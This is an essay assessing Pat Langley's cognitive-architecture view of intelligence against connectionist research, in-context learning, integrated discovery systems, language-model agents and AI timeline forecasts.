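Connectionists also dispute the first item on Langley's list, separate pieces of knowledge. In *Letting structure emerge*, McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010) compare the mind to an anthill. Its elaborate passages form as ants move grains of dirt when certain gases build up, though no ant has a plan of the whole network. The researchers think the structure of thought and language likewise arises from many simple processes that contain no rules or concepts. They argue mainly against the theory that people choose the most probable of several predefined structures, and they class that theory as one kind of symbolic approach.

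The English past tense is a standard example. A symbolic account has a rule that turns "bake" into "baked" and a separate store for exceptions such as "took". Connectionist models handle both with the same set of connections. McClelland and colleagues also argue that the units in symbolic theories are often only approximate. The word "memory", for instance, has more than two syllables but fewer than three.

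A network by Botvinick and Plaut is more directly relevant to Langley's position. It learned tasks that people would break into parts and subparts, but it had no explicit representation of that hierarchy. ICARUS performs such tasks with an explicit hierarchy of skills. So we can't tell from hierarchical behaviour alone whether a mind contains hierarchical symbol structures.

Some of the connectionists' evidence concerns abilities that Langley leaves out of intelligence. Infants of eight to ten months who have repeatedly found a toy in one place will reach there again after watching someone hide it elsewhere. Experimenters can make this error appear or disappear by changing the delay before the reach or the number of earlier reaches, which suggests that it comes from how the infant plans a movement. The traditional explanation is that infants don't yet believe objects exist independently of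 their own actions. The experiments are a good argument against explaining every action by a belief, but Langley could reply that reaching is a motor skill.

Another finding partly supports him. People with plenty of time could use a causal story to make correct, explicit predictions about a series of events, but when they had to respond very quickly to the same regularities, they seemed to learn by something like adjusting connections. McClelland and colleagues cite this to show that a theory must explain mechanism as well as outcome. It also fits the view that deliberate thinking, the main subject of Langley's theory, works differently from fast responses.

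### Learning in training and learning from a prompt

Whether neural networks can learn from a few cases depends on the kind of learning. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strong its connections are. After training, the network can use examples in its input to handle a new task without changing its weights. With language models, that input is the prompt, and researchers call this in-context learning.

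Irie and Lake (2024), in *Neural networks that overcome classic challenges through practice*, reviewed attempts to train networks specifically to learn in this way. They argue that networks have often seemed bad at learning from few examples because ordinary training neither rewards them for improving at it nor gives them the chance to. Their remedy is to make each training exercise a small learning problem.

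In one exercise, the network might be shown that "skip" means A, "jump" means B and "jump twice" means B B. It must then work out that "skip twice" means A A. Other exercises give the words different meanings, so memorising what "skip" means won't help. Training adjusts the weights θ to maximise P_θ(answer | examples, question) over many such exercises. The network gradually acquires a general ability to learn quickly, which it then uses without further changes to its weights.

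Irie and Lake report that this approach has narrowed the gap with people at combining familiar parts in new ways, learning from few examples, avoiding catastrophic forgetting and reasoning in several steps. They leave open whether everyday life gives children the right kind of practice. Hansen and colleagues doubted that people often face explicit exercises of this sort, but suggested that following written instructions or taking a teacher's corrections might serve the same purpose.

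A network that learns from a prompt comes close to having several of the features on Langley's list. It needs few cases, and it interprets them with knowledge it already has. But it doesn't accumulate expertise. Because its weights stay the same, it loses what it learned once the examples leave its input, unless someone stores them and supplies them again. Training leaves lasting knowledge, but it is slow and can overwrite earlier knowledge. People can learn quickly and retain what they learn, so Langley's criticism stands on this point.

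It also holds for the total amount of data. Irie and Lake point out that the best language models learn from trillions of words, while children learn a language from millions. That is a difference of more than a thousandfold. The comparison is not quite fair, because some of the text goes towards teaching the models a great deal that no child knows.

MacLellan, Matsakis and Langley doubted that so much general training was even useful. They cited a 2022 study in which models trained only on material from the target subject did about as well as models first trained on a large general collection. But all the models in that study learned the target subject by changing their weights. A prompt with three examples contains far too little to train a model from scratch, so most of the model's ability in that case must come from its earlier training.

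Statistical learning can also help a symbolic learner. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a system that learns concepts from a few examples. It uses a language model to generate possible descriptions in ordinary English and probability theory to weigh them against the examples. Earlier programs that learned symbolic concepts needed a special language for each domain, and either a hand-designed search or enormous computing power. The paper evaluates the new system on human data from two concept-learning experiments. The system uses statistical learning to produce new concepts, which Langley found cognitive architectures bad at doing, though it isn't a cognitive architecture itself.

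## What does his position imply for AI capabilities, and how has it fared?

Langley has said more about what AI will lack than about when human-level AI will arrive. In his 2017 paper he warned that neglecting synthetic research might lead AI to produce only "idiot savants", but he gave no date. He later made a detailed case for integration in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery* (Langley, 2024), where he argued that a program can't pursue long-term scientific research on its own until it combines abilities that researchers have mostly studied one at a time.

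### A machine that does science

One of Langley's examples is an undersea robot that explores a deep trench and meets unfamiliar rocks and animals. It should sort them into categories, then find laws about how they interact, and then explain what it finds. Each step uses the results of the one before. In chemistry, for example, a program can't state that acids react with alkalis to form salts until it has the categories *acid*, *alkali* and *salt*. It can then use that law to decide where to look for an equation relating the amounts. Once it has laws, it can try to explain them by hidden structures, causes or processes.

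Langley adds two supporting abilities: deciding what to observe or test, and finding ways to measure it. Researchers have made progress on each of these abilities, but mostly in separate programs, with people preparing the input. In the planetary example, someone had already chosen distance and period as the quantities to compare.

Joining the programs creates problems that none of them has alone. If new evidence leads the system to split acids into two classes, every law that mentions acids may need to change. Langley suggests that the system record which results depend on which, so it can find the ones to revise.

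Langley names several partial successes. IDS, a program he described with Bernd Nordhausen in 1993, formed categories, then qualitative laws, then equations, and rediscovered laws of heat and momentum. Adam, a "robot scientist" from 2009, designed experiments on yeast genes, ran them with a robotic arm and revised its model of the yeast's metabolism. He also counts AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a partial integration, so he doesn't require every part of an integrated system to be symbolic. He even thinks a higher-level system can use networks that nobody can interpret as measuring instruments, and test theories with their output.

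As a practical test, he proposes a simulated chemistry laboratory in which a program would try to reproduce a century of progress. Researchers could measure how much of the known chemistry it recovered and how many experiments it needed.

*Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) objects that Simon and Langley's programs dealt only with the "easy problem" of science, finding a good answer to a question that people have already specified, while the hard problem is working out what to ask. Langley acknowledges that his 2024 paper leaves out problem formulation, so a system with every ability he describes might still need people to supply its questions.

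### What Langley has not predicted

Langley ended the 2024 paper by saying that integrated discovery would keep AI researchers busy "for many years to come". This is the closest he comes to a forecast, and it concerns only scientific discovery. He seems not to have published a predicted date for human-level AI.

He also seems to have published no sustained assessment of the language models that followed GPT-3. ML Anthology lists 77 of his publications up to 2025, and none has a title about language models or forecasts, though the list omits the journal he founded in 2012. Georgia Tech's *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2025), the announcement of a talk he gave that August, mentions the "general excitement" about AI and then turns to equations and models of processes. In the 2024 paper he remarks that discovery programs have always been generative, since they produce new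 candidates from a starting point, but he does not assess the systems now called generative AI.

In his 2025 review of planning, Langley credited machine learning with recent successes in vision, language and game playing, but wrote that learning for planning had made comparatively slow progress.

The following three expectations are inferences from his position, and he has not stated them in this form:

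- **Scaling alone gives uneven, narrow skill.** This follows from his warning about studying parts in isolation and his view that statistical learning plays a minor role in intelligence.
- **Breadth arrives with integration.** If the parts of a mind constrain each other, a system should become broadly capable when researchers make those parts work together.
- **Timelines depend on research ideas more than on computing power.** He thinks fast hardware drew AI away from its original aim, and that some missing abilities will probably require new architectures.

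### Has scaling produced narrow skill?

The evidence on breadth mostly counts against the first inference. Language models hold long conversations, discuss stories and draw up plans, so one system has many of the high-level abilities on Langley's list. In a *Nature* commentary reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks conclude that some artificial systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

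AI systems have become less narrow, but their abilities are still uneven. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored perfectly on the AIME, a very hard American high school math contest, in December 2025, but scored below 75 percent on a contest for third and fourth graders. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell similarly describes models that exceed people on advanced mathematics yet sometimes fail elementary problems, or that answer a question correctly but struggle when it is reworded.

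GPT-5.2's contest scores are partly evidence against Langley's position and partly evidence for it. The AIME requires reasoning in several steps, so a perfect score is hard to reconcile with his view that statistical learning plays a minor role, at least in machines. But a savant could also get a perfect score, and the model's lower score on easier problems is the kind of weakness we would expect from his warning. Both scores date from December 2025, so they don't show how uneven the newest models are.

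Language models may have trouble with changes in wording because they respond to the words themselves, so a different phrasing can alter every later step. A symbolic program that translates two versions of a question into the same symbol structure will normally treat them alike from then on. Symbolic programs don't escape the problem entirely, because something still has to do the translating. ICARUS relied on its simulator and its programmers for this.

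The prediction of uneven skill has therefore done better than the prediction of narrow skill. Part of the reason may be that Langley's distinction between analytic and synthetic research doesn't fit language models well. Developers trained these models on a single objective, predicting text, but the text covered much of what people think and write about. Predicting the next line of a proof, a recipe or a quarrel calls on different abilities, so the training did not isolate one facet of intelligence.

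### Do language-model agents count as integrated systems?

Many developers now build agents, programs in which a language model works towards a goal in repeated steps, using tools and stored notes. If someone asks an agent to repair a program that fails its tests, the prompt contains the request and the error message. The model generates a command to open a file, and the surrounding software runs the command and adds the file's contents to the prompt. The model then proposes a change, the software runs the tests again, and the loop continues until they pass.

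This is close to the recognise-act cycle. In the 2017 paper, Langley listed five assumptions that most cognitive architectures share, and an agent of this kind meets some of them better than others.

| Assumption | In a symbolic architecture | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term memory are separate | Current beliefs and goals; stored rules | The prompt; the network's weights and saved notes |
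| Memories hold separate symbol structures | Every rule is a separate item | True of notes and code, but not of the weights |
| Matching patterns brings knowledge into use | A rule applies when its conditions hold | The network computes a continuation of the prompt |
| Thinking runs in cycles | Match, choose, act | Read the prompt, generate a step, add the result |
| Steps combine into larger structures | One rule's result lets another apply | Each result becomes part of the next prompt |

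Early in the development of language agents, Sumers and colleagues (2023) compared a language model to a production system, the kind of rule-based program that ICARUS and Soar grew out of, in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. A production rule rewrites one string of symbols as another, and a language model similarly extends a string X to X Y, although it samples Y from many possible continuations instead of following a fixed rule. They acknowledged that people can read a rule but not billions of parameters. They also thought that scale and pre-training gave language models "massive advantages".

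Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025) identified designs in older architectures that research groups had arrived at partly independently, then looked for the same designs in systems based on language models. If engineers who are just trying to make agents work keep returning to separate memories and repeated cycles, Langley's tradition was probably right that these are useful parts of a mind.

Langley could still deny that most agents have a cognitive architecture. In 2017 he distinguished cognitive architectures from ordinary software architectures, which constrain the design much less. A cognitive architecture makes strong assumptions about how the mind represents knowledge, and its modules usually work on the same memories. Developers often connect a language model to a search engine or a calculator without making any such assumptions. But developers also added parts to older cognitive architectures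 over time. Langley noted that the versions of Soar and ACT-R that controlled robots used new modules that were arguably not part of their core theories, and that Soar gained its separate memory for past experiences late.

The harder issue for him is where an agent's breadth of knowledge comes from. ICARUS needed hand-made concepts and basic skills before it could learn to turn right, whereas a language model has usable knowledge of driving, cooking and algebra before anyone builds an agent around it. Kirk, Wray and Laird (2023), who work on Soar, conceded that earlier approaches had not produced large amounts of knowledge routinely and cheaply. *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents* lists these approaches as writing knowledge by hand, learning from experience and learning from instruction, and includes Langley's own work among its examples. Language models,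 they wrote, offered "a huge breadth of potential knowledge", though it was challenging to exploit.

The surrounding structure mostly adds control and persistence. An agent that saves notes can use them in a later session, which partly makes up for weights that don't change after training. The structure can also make better use of what the model knows. Zhu and Simmons (2024), in *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model*, used a language model to supply the initial knowledge of a cognitive agent that did kitchen tasks. This agent was more efficient than one that relied on a language model throughout, and it could cope with new environments. The result is evidence for integration, although kitchen work is too narrow to show that integration produces breadth.

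Some members of Langley's research community now divide the work in a similar way. In *L.E.A.R.N*, Smith and MacLellan (2025) describe a system in which a language model proposes solutions and, where necessary, new basic actions, and a hierarchical task network then checks and organises them. They consider task networks brittle and slow to learn on their own, and language models unreliable on their own. Their design keeps Langley's symbol structures but builds them from the proposals of a statistically trained model.

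Two comparisons would help separate the contributions of integration and training. Researchers could keep the model and remove its memory, tools and planning loop, then keep those parts and substitute a much weaker model. Integration would be the more likely source of breadth if the first change made the system fail at more kinds of task, and training would be if the second did. Langley's community may not run such tests. In *ACS-25*, the call for its 2025 conference, MacLellan (2025) welcomed comparisons with earlier systems and benchmarks but did not expect them, particularly for new capabilities with nothing comparable to measure against.

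Even those comparisons could miss integration inside a network. A model trained on long tasks may learn to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes without separate modules for each. Its abilities would then work together, as Langley thinks they must, but through training rather than design. Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* supports this approach.

### Ideas, computing power and dates

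Mathematics scores give a rough measure of how fast AI has advanced without the architecture Langley wanted. According to Tenenbaum, OpenAI's o1 scored among the top 0.1 percent of American high school students on the AIME in December 2024, but couldn't successfully play tic-tac-toe. GPT-5.2 achieved its perfect score a year later. The record contradicts the third inference if it means that progress in high-level reasoning had to wait for research on cognitive architectures.

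A weaker version of Langley's position survives, because models such as o1 were not simply larger copies of GPT-3. OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem at length before answering, which was a new idea as well as a new use for computing power. When progress needs both new ideas and computing power, it may have no single main cause. Langley could fairly point out that step-by-step reasoning was central to Newell and Simon's account of thinking, and Sutton could reply that the method succeeded because it made good use of more computation.

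Expert forecasts are much more cautious than the mathematical record might suggest. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions) said 2047.

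Like Langley's idea of intelligence, the milestone requires breadth and leaves out physical skill. But it is much stricter, since few people could match a strong professional in even two or three occupations. A system could have the full human range of thinking abilities and still fall short. The panel answered in April and May 2026. Its median answer was far in the future, but the members may not share Langley's reasons for doubting scaling.

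His position doesn't by itself imply a late date for human-level AI. A forecaster can extend the trend in hardware and spending if computing power is the main constraint. But if an idea is missing, someone might find it next year or not for fifty years, and a system built on it might need little computing power. ICARUS learned to drive its simulated car in 2006, with the computers available then. Anyone who accepts the third inference should therefore give a wide range of dates, including some early ones.
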